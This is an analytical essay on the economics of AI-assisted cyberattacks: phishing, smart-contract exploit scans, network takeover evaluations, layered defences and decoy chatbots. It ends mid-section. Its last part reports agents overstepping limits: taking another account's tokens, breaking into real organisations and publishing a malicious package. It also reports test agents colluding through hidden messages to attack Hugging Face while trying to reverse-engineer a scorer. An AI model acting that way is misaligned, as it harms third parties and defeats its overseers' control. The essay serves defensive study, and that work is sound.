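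Suppose phishing can yield a total of $10 million a year no matter how many people do it, and phishers could earn $10,000 a year in ordinary work. Their number will grow to about 1,000, at which point they earn $10,000 each on average. If AI tools then let in people without technical skills, who could otherwise earn only $5,000, the number can grow to 2,000 and average earnings can fall to $5,000. The $10 million total may also shrink as victims become warier and banks tighten their checks.

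This is a good reason to doubt that the profits Heiding and colleagues calculated would last. They say the profits may hold only in the short run, and they cite a 2016 simulation by Konradt and colleagues in which phishing paid so badly that only people with a strong taste for risk would choose it. But at the global wage, an AI email costs 9 cents and brings in $1.72, so the average gain could drop 20-fold before phishing paid no better than ordinary work. The theory also doesn't predict how long that would take.

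Its weak point is that it assumes a fixed pool of money. If personalised emails work on people who ignore ordinary spam, as the trial suggests, AI enlarges that pool. Total losses could then rise even while the typical phisher earns less.

The fraud figures these researchers cite can't show whether this has happened. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI data in which reported phishing incidents rose by over 200% between 2019 and 2023. Most of that period came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a count of incidents doesn't measure money. Gressel and colleagues cite more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency laundered through scam-linked accounts in four years. Romance-baiting still ran mainly on human labour in that period, so the figure shows how much such scams can earn but not how much AI added.

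Collecting the money is the other limit. In Heiding's calculation, a campaign with the median conversion rate needs about 125 victims at $136 each to recover the cost of its software. If the money comes from bank accounts, the attacker needs 63 to 125 money mules, each handling one or two transfers, to break even. The calculation leaves out the cost of finding and paying them.

Romance-baiting, like ransomware, largely avoids this limit because the victims send the money themselves. They often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars each, enough to pay for a great many failed conversations. Cheap AI conversation should therefore make more difference to these scams than to the theft of bank passwords, where the hard part is getting money out of the accounts.

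## Have low-success AI hacking campaigns paid for themselves?

The clearest evidence comes from attacks on smart contracts, where a simulated campaign only just made a profit. A smart contract is a program that holds cryptocurrency and moves it automatically. It runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A flaw in a smart contract can let an attacker withdraw the money directly, without the money mules that bank thieves need to move stolen funds. An attacker can also test an attack easily by copying the ledger onto a private machine and seeing whether the attack makes money there.

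### A profit of $218

In October 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project run with Anthropic, had AI agents search 2,849 recently launched smart contracts that had no known flaws. The agents worked on simulated copies, so nobody lost any money. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 tried each contract once and found two flaws, which would have brought in $3,694. The computing cost $3,476, so the profit would have been $218.

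Storm's pharmacy campaign took in a similar sum from over 100,000 times as many attempts. The table compares them, assuming that Storm's spammer paid the market price for delivery.

| | Storm's pharmacy spam | GPT-5 contract scan |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 347.6 million | 2,849 |
| Successes | 28 | 2 |
| Success rate (p) | 1 in 12.4 million | 1 in 1,425 |
| Cost per attempt (c) | $0.00008 | $1.22 |
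| Gain per success (V) | $49 | $1,847 |
| Break-even success rate | 1 in 610,000 | 1 in 1,514 |
| Profit | −$26,400 | $218 |

An agent run cost about 15,000 times as much as a spam message. But the scan's success rate was 8,700 times as high as spam's and its gain per success was 38 times as large, which put it about 6% above break-even.

That margin is too thin to prove much. If the true success rate is one in 1,425, a repeat of the scan on similar contracts would find one flaw or none about 40% of the time. The two flaws were worth roughly $2,500 and $1,200, so neither alone would have covered the cost. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the same two flaws, but the researchers calculated the profit for GPT-5 because it cost less to run. Sonnet would have lost money if it had cost over 6% more to run than GPT-5.

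The $3,476 also covers only computing. At the average American wage that Heiding and colleagues used, $218 pays for about six hours of work, and building the agent surely took longer. An attacker could recover that set-up cost over repeated scans, but would need a lot of them at a profit of $218 each.

The value of a flaw also changes from month to month. In June, when the most money was available, the larger flaw would have yielded nearly $19,000, and the same scan would have made a profit of over $16,000. By October, other people were after the money too. Four days after the agents found the smaller flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous hacker took the money exposed by the larger flaw and returned it to its owners.

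### Most of the selecting happened before the agent started

The researchers began with 9.4 million contracts launched over six months on the Binance Smart Chain blockchain. They kept those that issued a standard type of token (73,542), then those whose tokens people had traded in September (39,000), then those with public source code (23,500). Dropping every contract with less than $1,000 available for trading left the 2,849 contracts. Running GPT-5 on all 9.4 million would have cost about $11.5 million.

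These filters do the job of the classifier in Herley's model at very little cost. They mostly pick out contracts that hold money rather than contracts with flaws. Xiao and colleagues expect real attackers to go further and use clues in contracts' code and history to skip those unlikely to have a usable flaw. If such a clue had halved the list without excluding either flaw, the profit would have risen from $218 to almost $2,000.

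Xiao and colleagues also expect computing costs to fall sharply. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens used in a successful attack fell by about 70%, and they conclude that an attacker can now get 3.4 times as many successes from the same budget. But 2,847 of the 2,849 runs in the scan found nothing, and cutting the cost of two average runs by 70% would have saved less than two dollars. Their conclusion holds only if failed runs also use about 70% fewer tokens, and an agent that finds nothing may well keep searching for as long as before.

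### Why benchmark earnings look so much larger

Agents have taken very large sums in benchmarks of the same kind of attack. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 past thefts from smart contracts. The top agent, which used GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million in simulation at a cost of $2.39 per case, or about $120,000 for every dollar of computing. In a benchmark by Xiao and colleagues, ten models with eight tries each broke into 207 of 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025, and took $550 million.

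Xiao and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate a profit from such figures, because the researchers chose contracts they knew to be vulnerable. An attacker also has to pay for runs on contracts that aren't vulnerable.

This explains only part of the gap. If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, an attacker paying $2.39 a run spends $2,390 to reach each flawed contract. The agent in *CyberChainBench* took an average of $287,000 per case, so it would still earn back more than 100 times its costs. The October scan barely broke even, although its success rate was also roughly one in 1,000. The rest of the gap comes from V. A list of past thefts mostly contains contracts that were worth robbing, while the average flaw in the scan was worth $1,847.

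Models may also have read about old thefts in their training data, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at thefts after the date when that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 still broke into 13 of 20 contracts robbed after that date, so memory doesn't explain most of its success. Three models together took $4.6 million from 19 contracts, but two contracts supplied 92% of the money. The other 17 averaged about $22,000 each. In the study, earnings depended mainly on how much money a contract held and hardly at all on how complex its code was.

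An attacker who relies on rare, large payoffs can go broke before the first success, like the attacker Herley describes. Xiao and colleagues' main finding, that simulated earnings doubled every 1.3 months, also depends heavily on which models exploited the two richest contracts.

Success rates can understate an agent's ability too. On the richest contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus also looked for the same weakness elsewhere. A benchmark that counts successes would score the two runs equally. The gain V therefore depends on the agent as well as the target.

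### When somebody else is scanning too

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, work out what happens when attackers and defenders run the same scanner. Each side pays c per scan, and each has an even chance of reaching a flaw before the other. With density d, the share of contracts that have an exploitable flaw, an attacker's average profit per scan is

dV/2 − c.

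The attacker breaks even when V = 2c/d, where V is the money at risk in a flawed contract, c is the cost of a scan, and d is the share of contracts that have a flaw. At $3 per scan and one flawed contract in 1,000, V is $6,000. Defenders in this model are outsiders who report flaws for a reward, typically 10% of the money at risk, so they break even at $60,000. If only one contract in 10,000 has a flaw, the break-even points rise to $60,000 for attackers and $600,000 for defenders.

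The gap grows as attackers and defenders reinvest their earnings. A $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 more scans, while the $10,000 reward for reporting the same flaw pays for about 3,300. Gervais and Zhou conclude that scanning for rewards could become unsustainable unless rewards approach the full value of the theft or defenders' costs fall tenfold.

This applies to reward hunters. A contract's owner stands to lose all the money, and needs to scan only one contract.

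The $6,000 threshold is too low because the formula assumes that a scan finds every flaw. In the paper's tests on 36 past thefts, the best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of runs. That raises the attacker's threshold to about $11,100 if both sides miss the same flaws, or $7,600 if they miss different ones, so that each sometimes has no rival. The average o3-pro run cost $3.59 rather than $3, which raises either threshold by another fifth.

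Rivals would also have turned the October scan into a loss. With a 50% chance of a rival reaching each flaw first, the average revenue would have halved to $1,847 and the campaign would have lost about $1,600.

The speed of rivals therefore matters. Gervais and Zhou could date 19 of the flaws precisely. About half stayed open for more than a day before a thief used them, and about 39% for more than a week. (The paper gives the first period as 24 days, but only 24 hours fits its table of success rates.) Most of those thefts happened before agents could do this work, so rivals were already fast.

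In their tests, a cheap, unreliable agent also cost less per success than a more reliable one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about three cents per run and succeeded in 15% of runs on vulnerable contracts, against $3.59 and 54% for o3-pro. If one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable, each success costs about $200 with Flash and $6,600 with o3-pro.

But Gervais and Zhou also allow $3 per contract for infrastructure, which brings the cost of a success to about $19,800 with Flash and $12,200 with o3-pro, making o3-pro, the more reliable model, the cheaper one. An unreliable agent is cheaper only when the other costs of an attempt are very small. Those costs were very small for Storm's owners because the owners of the hijacked computers paid them.

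### Computing is a small part of the cost of breaking into a network

Company networks are harder to put a price on. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated one called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten runs, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

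AISI reported a month later in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six runs out of ten and GPT-5.5 finished three out of ten.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that on AISI's shorter hacking tasks, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and under $60 at most. The runs on The Last Ones had a limit of 100 million tokens. If each cost $120, twice that maximum, a complete takeover would cost roughly $400 with three successes in ten runs and $200 with six. Newer models may cost more per token. A human expert would cost $2,400 for 20 hours at $120 an hour.

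Either figure is tiny next to the ransom a company might pay, but the simulation leaves out most of an attacker's costs. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI says it therefore can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

An invented example shows how much these omissions could matter. Suppose that access to a company's network costs $1,000, the computing for each run costs $120, the agent takes over the network in 30% of runs, and a quarter of the victims pay. The attacks then break even if the average ransom is about $15,000. If defenders cut the agent's success rate to 1%, the break-even ransom rises to about $450,000. Free computing would lower both figures by only about a tenth. The example counts the $1,000 in every run because an intruder who sets off an alarm may well lose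 the access. In AISI's simulation, a failed run wastes only tokens, and the next run starts afresh.

More importantly, the computing budget sets how small an attempt can be. In its shorter tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token limit raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If cost is proportional to tokens and the longer run costs $10, the shorter one costs 40 cents. A success then costs an average of $33 with long runs and $8 with short ones, so an attacker with plenty of targets would do better with short runs, despite their lower success rate.

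A spammer's strategy of countless tiny attempts works for short tasks but not for long ones, where a tiny attempt has no chance of success. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model in its tests completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. More generally, the fewest tokens any agent used to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a skilled human. A task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, one that takes an hour needs millions, and one that takes a week needs billions. Newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens, so this minimum may fall.

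Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit. In a post that Willison (2026) discusses, Drew Breunig compares this to "proof of work", in which Bitcoin miners earn money by using up computing power. He argues that defenders must spend more tokens finding flaws in a system than attackers will spend exploiting them. This seems right, but the break-even rule limits what a profit-seeking attacker will spend. If a system is worth $5,000 to a thief, the thief won't spend more than $5,000 attacking it, and will spend much less if success is unlikely.

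### How many attacks will people actually attempt?

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the harm from whole attacks. For each of nine types of attack, they multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. They calculate the chance of success from the chance of completing each step, so small gains in reliability compound. Ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time give a 35% chance overall, while ten at 95% give 60%.

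The AI systems available in 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine models. None of the four numbers accounted for most of the increase across all the models, so AI seemed to raise both the number of attacks and their quality. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

For one type of attack, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while a number of attempts has no such limit. Still, the argument that unreliable agents are dangerous depends on the number of attempts, where the experts were least certain. Cost per attempt isn't one of these four numbers, so the experts had to allow for it when they estimated how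 often attackers would try.

Attackers have historically tried much less than they could. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite evidence that mass web attacks used only about 100 of the 50,000 software flaws listed in public databases. They explain this with fixed costs. An attacker pays upfront for the skilled labour to turn a flaw into a working attack, but running the attack then costs little, and the income shrinks gradually as people update their software. A second flaw in the same program mostly exposes machines the attacker can already reach, so it is better to wait until the old attack becomes less effective.

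Suppose 100,000 machines have the same flaw, and owners fix 90% of them within six months, which is close to the pace in a study that Allodi and colleagues cite. The attacker earns ten cents a month from each machine they can reach until its owner updates it, or about 26 cents per machine on average. To break even, a new attack that costs $20,000 to build has to reach about 77,000 machines that the old one no longer can, and owners take nearly four months to fix that many. If AI cut the cost of building the attack to $2,000, the attacker would need only 7,700 such machines and could profitably move on after about six days.

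Allodi and colleagues predict that mass attackers will use only one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec supported all three predictions. The data predate AI agents, and cheaper attack development would weaken all three habits. Defenders who rely on attackers ignoring most flaws would then have to fix more flaws and fix them sooner.

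The model fits less well if an agent has to start afresh on every target, because Allodi and colleagues assume that running an attack costs almost nothing compared with building it. That assumption holds if an agent builds one attack and ordinary software then uses it on 100,000 machines. It doesn't hold for the smart contracts, because GPT-5 needed a new $1.22 run for each one and most of the money was spent on contracts without a usable flaw.

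Carlini and colleagues also expect AI to lower development costs enough to make attacks profitable on programs that were safe because few people used them. If a program has 5,000 users, each worth a dollar to an attacker, an attack that costs $20,000 to develop loses $15,000, while one that costs $2,000 makes $3,000.

The October scan is a small test of this idea, since its filters allowed contracts with as little as $1,000 available for trading. Running GPT-5 cost an average of $1,738 in computing for each flaw it found. A flaw worth $1,500 wouldn't have covered that average, even if the attacker had no other costs.

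## How do defenders make repeated attempts fail?

Copies of the same attack on one target tend to all fail or all succeed, so making more attempts helps the attacker only if the attempts differ. AI agents might be able to vary their attempts. Lohn (2026) models how much defence would be needed to keep attackers out if every attempt were independent of the others.

### Layers of defence

An intruder in a company's network may have to get past a password, a firewall, antivirus software, restricted permissions and a program that looks for unusual behaviour. Let q be the chance that one such layer fails to stop an attempt, and n the number of layers. (Lohn writes p for q, but here p already stands for the success rate of a whole attempt.) If the layers fail independently, an attempt gets through all of them with probability p = q^n. The chance of at least one breach in N independent attempts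 is then

1 − (1 − q^n)^N.

The retry formula still applies, with q^n in place of p, where q is the share of attempts each layer lets through and n is the number of layers. Because n is an exponent, adding layers can offset a huge increase in attempts. Ten weak layers that each let through 43% of attempts keep the chance of a breach at 0.1% against five attempts, and 25 such layers keep it below that against a million. Improving the layers also helps, since an attempt would be 37 times less likely to succeed if each of the ten let through 30% instead of 43%.

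Adding layers also raises the value a target must have for an attacker to break even. If an attempt has a 43% chance of passing each of ten layers, about one attempt in 4,600 succeeds, so a $2 agent run pays only if the target is worth more than about $9,300. Two more layers raise that to about $50,000. A fivefold fall in the price of a run would roughly cancel the effect of those two layers.

Real layers often fail together, though. A stolen administrator's password may open most of them at once. If one attempt in 10,000 finds such a password, 10,000 attempts have at least a 63% chance of success regardless of the number of layers. Attempts aren't fully independent either, since copies of one agent probably share blind spots, and this helps the defender. The two errors have opposite effects on the estimated risk, and Lohn has no data on which is larger.

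Layers can also work by slowing intruders down while defenders look for them, even when the layers stop nobody. If beating a layer takes an intruder as long as defenders take, on average, to notice, the chance of getting past each layer unnoticed is 37%. If AI makes both sides faster by the same factor, that chance stays the same, though attackers can fit in more attempts. If only the attacker doubles in speed, the chance rises to 61%, and the defender needs twice as many layers to compensate.

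Lohn gives some reasons to doubt that attackers will gain much speed. Attackers who use phishing have to wait for people to respond, and they can copy files only as fast as the network connection allows. Defenders can also slow attackers by throttling transfers or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Many attackers already work slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

### Attackers who learn from failure

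The formula above treats an attempt that beats nine layers and fails at the tenth as a complete waste. A real intruder who had found a working password would keep it. In Lohn's model of learning attackers, a layer once beaten stays beaten until the defenders notice. Each layer then costs an average of (1−q)/q failed tries, and all n layers cost

n(1 − q)/q.

If a defense has 15 layers that each stop 95% of tries, an attacker needs 20 tries on average to beat each layer, 19 of them failures. An attacker who learned nothing along the way would need 20^15 attempts, or about 33 billion billion, to get through all 15. An attacker who learns to beat one layer at a time would fail about 285 times. Splitting a 40-hour task into stages and repeating only the stages that fail saves work for the same reason.

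Each of those failures gives the defender a chance to notice the attacker. If each has a 5% chance of giving the attacker away, the chance of getting through all 285 undetected is 0.95^285, or one in 2.2 million. With 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is just under 5%. Doubling the number of attackers would raise that chance to almost 9%, while doubling the number of layers instead would cut it to about one in 50 million.

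But the 5% breach risk assumes that every attacker needs exactly the average number of tries. In practice, some succeed early and escape notice. On any try, the attacker has a 5% chance of beating the layer and a 4.75% chance of failing and being noticed. Otherwise, they fail unnoticed and try again. The chance of beating a layer before the defenders notice is therefore 5/(5 + 4.75), or 51%, rather than the 38% implied by the assumption. With 15 layers, four or five of the 100,000 attackers get through on average, and a breach is almost certain. Keeping the risk under 5% takes 22 layers. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, because each layer stops about half of the attackers who reach it, and ten times as many attackers require only three or four more layers.

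How fast the attackers learn matters more. In the extreme case that Lohn mentions, each layer stops an attacker only once. An attacker then gets through 15 layers after 15 failures and has a 46% chance of doing so unnoticed, so at least one of ten such attackers would almost certainly succeed. Nobody has measured where AI agents fall between these cases.

Lohn also assumes that once defenders notice an intruder, they work out which layers failed and repair all of them, for example by resetting passwords and patching software, so the next attacker has to start over. Suppose instead that they only remove the intruder, and the attacker sends in another copy of the agent that knows everything earlier copies learned. The attack then takes 285 failures in total, and the defenders catch about 14 copies before one gets in.

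Lohn leaves out this kind of sharing because attackers would worry about defenders listening in. That assumption is sensible for rival criminals on a forum, but it doesn't apply to one person running a thousand copies of an agent. Lohn also leaves out an effect that hurts attackers. A patch prompted by one attacker shuts out everyone else who was using the same flaw.

Lohn acknowledges that layers burden legitimate users but doesn't include that burden in the model. If each layer wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate actions, 22 layers would block 20% of them. More sensitive alarms also add work, since somebody has to investigate the false ones. If AI makes false alarms easy to check, defenders could tolerate more of them.

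Detection also adds to the cost per attempt. Suppose a try costs a in computing, defenders notice it with probability d, and an attacker who is noticed loses K. The expected cost per try is then c = a + dK. In the earlier example, access to a company's network cost $1,000. If each try carries a 5% chance of losing that access, the expected loss is $50 per try, compared with perhaps $2 for computing. Free computing would then cut the cost of a try by only about 4%.

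### What happens when both sides scale up

Defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) concludes that if both sides put more and more effort into finding flaws, attackers benefit first and defenders later.

In this model, a program has a fixed number of flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has nine usable flaws on average, because the two sides rarely find the same one. The average rises to 25 if each side finds 50, but falls back to nine if each finds 90, and to zero if each finds all 100.

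Garfinkel and Dafoe also conclude that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they suggest that automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human experts do. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the same two flaws in the smart contract scan, which is a little evidence for this.

Defenders have the advantage only if they find most of the flaws, and find them faster than programmers add new ones. Fixing flaws also takes time, and an attacker can use a published flaw on any machine whose owner hasn't updated it.

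Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing for future work, and it is hard to see how their result would apply to it. A company can patch a software flaw once for everybody, but it has no equivalent fix for people's susceptibility to deception. The other defences against mass fraud try to make it unprofitable, including by cutting off payment.

### Putting a price on each attempt

In 1992, Dwork and Naor proposed fighting spam by making senders spend money or computing work on each message. As Herley recounts their argument, when unwanted messages greatly outnumber legitimate ones, requiring a small amount for every message hurts spammers a lot and other senders very little.

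A current example is Anubis, a program that websites use to keep out AI companies' crawlers, which copy their pages. It makes each visitor's computer solve a small puzzle. In *Anubis*, Ormandy worked out what this costs a crawler. At the default setting, a puzzle takes about 65,000 calculations, and a small virtual machine that Google offers for free can do about two million a second. Ormandy guessed the number of sites using Anubis from the project's 11,508 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The free machine could solve the puzzles for all of them in six minutes, and each solution gives access for a week. The bill wouldn't reach a cent a month until several million sites used Anubis.

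The puzzle costs ordinary visitors more than it costs crawlers. Zakaria (2026) points out that a crawler solves it once and reuses the result, while a person has to wait several seconds. If the person's time is worth $20 an hour, even a two-second wait costs about a cent.

Anubis does seem to have worked for a while. According to Scrappey's *what is anubis firewall*, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported in August 2025 that Anubis had blocked most AI crawlers for several months, but that many had since learned to solve its puzzles. Scrappey sells crawling tools and has an interest in saying that crawlers can get through, but Ormandy's arithmetic makes the claim believable. The puzzles probably kept crawlers out because their operators hadn't bothered to solve them, not because solving them was expensive.

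Charging for each email would do less against AI phishing than against spam like Storm's, even if attackers couldn't avoid the charge. A hundredth of a cent per message would have made Storm's spam unprofitable. For the automated emails in the calculation by Heiding and colleagues, the charge would have to exceed about $1.63 per email, and ordinary users would not put up with that.

A CAPTCHA requires human effort by setting a puzzle that people find easy and computers find hard. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, note that CAPTCHA-solving services have undermined this defense. An attacker will pay such a service if the attempt is worth more than the fee. An AI agent that can read a screen and click on the right picture would presumably lower the fee.

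Limits on the number of attempts hold up better when attempts get cheaper, because the attacker still can't make more of them. Suppose each try at an account has an independent 1% chance of success. An attacker who makes a hundred tries has a 63% chance of getting in, but if the account locks after five, the chance is 4.9%. The lock mainly protects accounts that are worth special effort, because an attacker who doesn't care whose account it is can make five tries at each of a million accounts. Limits on each sender are weaker still if new identities are cheap, and the Craigslist scammers' email accounts cost at most nine cents each.

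### Decoys

Herley suggests adding false targets that look plausible and yield nothing. This lowers the density of viable targets, which in his model forces the attacker to be stricter about whom to attack. In that model, if an attacker has a 90% classifier and a net gain of 20 times the cost, cutting the density from one in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces the share of the population that the attacker successfully attacks by a factor of 45. Cutting it from one in 100,000 to one in a million reduces that share by a factor of 3,500.

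These figures overstate what decoys can do. To cut density tenfold, defenders have to add nine decoys for every real person, or 900,000 in a town of 100,000 people. The decoys make the population ten times larger, so although the share of the population that falls victim drops 45-fold, the number of real victims drops only 4.5-fold. The corresponding drop at the lower density is 350-fold, but there the attacker was already finding almost nobody.

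Far fewer decoys are enough if they look like promising victims instead of average people. Suppose that an attack costs $20, a viable target yields a net $400, and 1,000 of the town's 100,000 people are viable. If 20 decoys look exactly like each viable person, or 20,000 decoys in total, the attacker wastes $400 on decoys for every $400 gained and can't profit at any cut-off. If automation cuts the cost of an attack to 20 cents, the same defense takes two million decoys. Decoys that only waste an attacker's effort therefore become much less effective as AI makes that effort cheaper.

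### Chatbots that answer scammers

Scam-baiters have long replied to scammers for fun, to waste their time. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot do this on the messaging service Telegram, replying to accounts that offered paid sexual video chats. Criminals use such offers for fraud and blackmail.

The researchers' software searched 98 groups and channels and found 120 accounts that seemed to be selling. It asked each one about prices, and if the seller replied, GPT-4 took over and played a curious customer. The conversation ended when the seller gave payment details or stopped answering. Sellers often sent those details as images, so the system could also read text in images. A researcher checked every message before it went out, which kept the study small.

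The researchers confirmed 53 of the accounts as active sellers. Of these, 30 (56.6%) gave payment details, eight broke off the conversation and 15 never answered. Yao and colleagues count the 30 as cases in which the chatbot passed for a human. That is a lenient test, because the median conversation lasted only three rounds and sellers want customers to know how to pay. None of the eight who broke off said they had spotted a bot. The researchers bought nothing, so they couldn't tell which sellers were frauds, and they didn't measure whether any seller lost money.

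*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluates a larger system that emails known scammers. Over five months it contacted 2,638 addresses, and 48.7% replied. About 32% of those who replied, or roughly 400 scammers, disclosed a bank account or other payment details. These conversations lasted 10.55 days on average, though half ended in less than four and a half days. The scammers' messages were about four times as long as the chatbot's, but they may have pasted in much of the text. Here too a person read each message before it went out, so the defenders also had to spend time checking.

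Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, built a chatbot for romance-baiting, in which the scammer may keep talking for months.

The account details are probably worth more than the wasted time, because banks can close the accounts and scammers struggle to replace money mules. Satyam and colleagues modeled this contest with AI agents as both the scammer and the decoy. The scammer doesn't know whether it is talking to a victim or a decoy, and updates its estimate after each message. It can continue, test the other side or give up. If it names an account to pay into, a decoy may report the account, and the scammer can't use it again.

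When 30% of contacts are decoys, the scammer gains an average of 53 points from a conversation with a real person and loses 32 points on one with a decoy. Scamming stops being worthwhile once decoys make up between 55% and 60% of contacts. That threshold depends on the point values, which the researchers mostly chose rather than measured. If the scammer lost a twentieth as many points on a decoy as it gained from a real person, scamming would be worthwhile until decoys made up 95% of contacts.

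Still, decoys need to outnumber only the people who reply, not the whole population. The believable email in the earlier example drew 2,000 replies. Chatbots would have to send about 2,800 more to make up 58% of all replies, or 40,000 more to make up 95%.

In this model, cutting the cost of each message to an eighth raises the AI scammers' average gain per conversation from 29 to 40 points. But the scammers also stay in conversations longer and give away more accounts, so their 50 mule accounts run out after 543 conversations instead of 758, and their total profit is about 22,000 points either way. Spreading the same number of decoys over eight times as many contacts raises the total about sevenfold. Having enough decoys therefore matters much more than the scammers' computing costs, at least if the scammers can't recruit new mules, as the model assumes.

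The decoys also have to stay convincing. If scammers become perfect at spotting the signs of a decoy and the decoys don't improve, the share of decoys that obtain an account number falls from 22.9% to 2.4%. Satyam and colleagues conclude that the defenders come out ahead if both sides improve at the same pace. But in the cases they list as equal pace, the decoys' disguise is always 0.15 to 0.25 ahead of the scammers' detection, on scales from 0 to 1. The scammers' average profit stays between 12 and 20 points in all the cases they compare, so better disguise gets the banks more account numbers but by itself does little to reduce that profit.

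## Does the comparison hold for a misaligned agent that does not seek profit?

Decoys and bank blacklists work by taking away an attacker's profit, so they do little against an attacker who doesn't want money. Herley says his condition that the average gain must exceed the cost applies only to attacks for money, and he leaves other attacks for future research. He adds that the condition no longer restrains attackers if an attempt costs nothing or a success is worth an unlimited amount. Defenders then have to assume, as older security models did, that the attacker will try everything, so they can't safely neglect any weakness.

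A misaligned agent, which pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, can come close to the case of costless attempts.

### Gain, cost and targets without a profit motive

In the break-even rule, V can be anything that keeps the agent trying. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes an OpenAI research model that needed test tokens, a practice cryptocurrency with no market value, for a training task. When the usual free sources gave it none, it found somebody else's account with enough tokens and spent them without permission. The tokens would have been worthless to a thief, but the model needed them to finish its task.

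An agent that does not seek profit also skips the stage Herley considers hardest, turning access into cash. So a shortage of money mules doesn't limit an agent that is looking for a file or a test answer.

The cost c usually falls on the developer or user, who pays for the computing. Within its budget of time or tokens, the agent loses nothing by trying again unless it has a better use for the budget, and a stuck agent has no better use. For a stuck agent, c/V is close to zero, so the rule favours another try even when success is very unlikely.

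The agent usually has fewer targets to choose from than a spammer. Storm had 348 million addresses, while an agent that needs one particular file has one target, and if one attempt on it fails, the others are likely to fail too. Some aims allow more targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking test in which a model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others on the real internet and broke into one company's application. Anthropic had mistakenly told the model that it had no internet access. The model stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

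### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a secret string as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

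OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

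The agents could already produce the secret string by cheating, but they assumed that the test's scoring software would also check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an effort to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

Under the break-even rule, V was zero and the agents had overestimated it. A criminal who makes that mistake loses money and eventually has to stop, but these agents couldn't run out of money because OpenAI was paying.

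Some agents had even less to lose. METR describes "self-risking experiments", in which an agent took a step that would probably ruin its own task to learn something useful to the rest. Recruiting agents looked for others with little budget left, or argued that an agent had already spoiled its chances and so would lose nothing. Of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack started, over 90% quickly joined. A few refused, and wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical.

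### Why spam may understate the danger

If an agent loses nothing by trying, the harm depends mainly on how many agents are running and how often one goes wrong. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one run in 23,500, a model broke into a real organisation. At that rate, a service that handles ten million runs a day would produce about 425 break-ins a day.

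That number is far too high for ordinary use, since it comes from hacking tests with safeguards switched off. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions. A 100-fold reduction would leave about four break-ins a day, and most users never ask an agent to hack anything. Still, Storm made its sales the same way, through an enormous number of attempts with a tiny success rate.

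A spammer's successes are also all about the same size, roughly $100 each for Storm, whereas one success by an agent can reach many victims. In one of Anthropic's six runs, the model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used the company's passwords and keys to get further into its infrastructure.

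### One exposed copy can stop the rest

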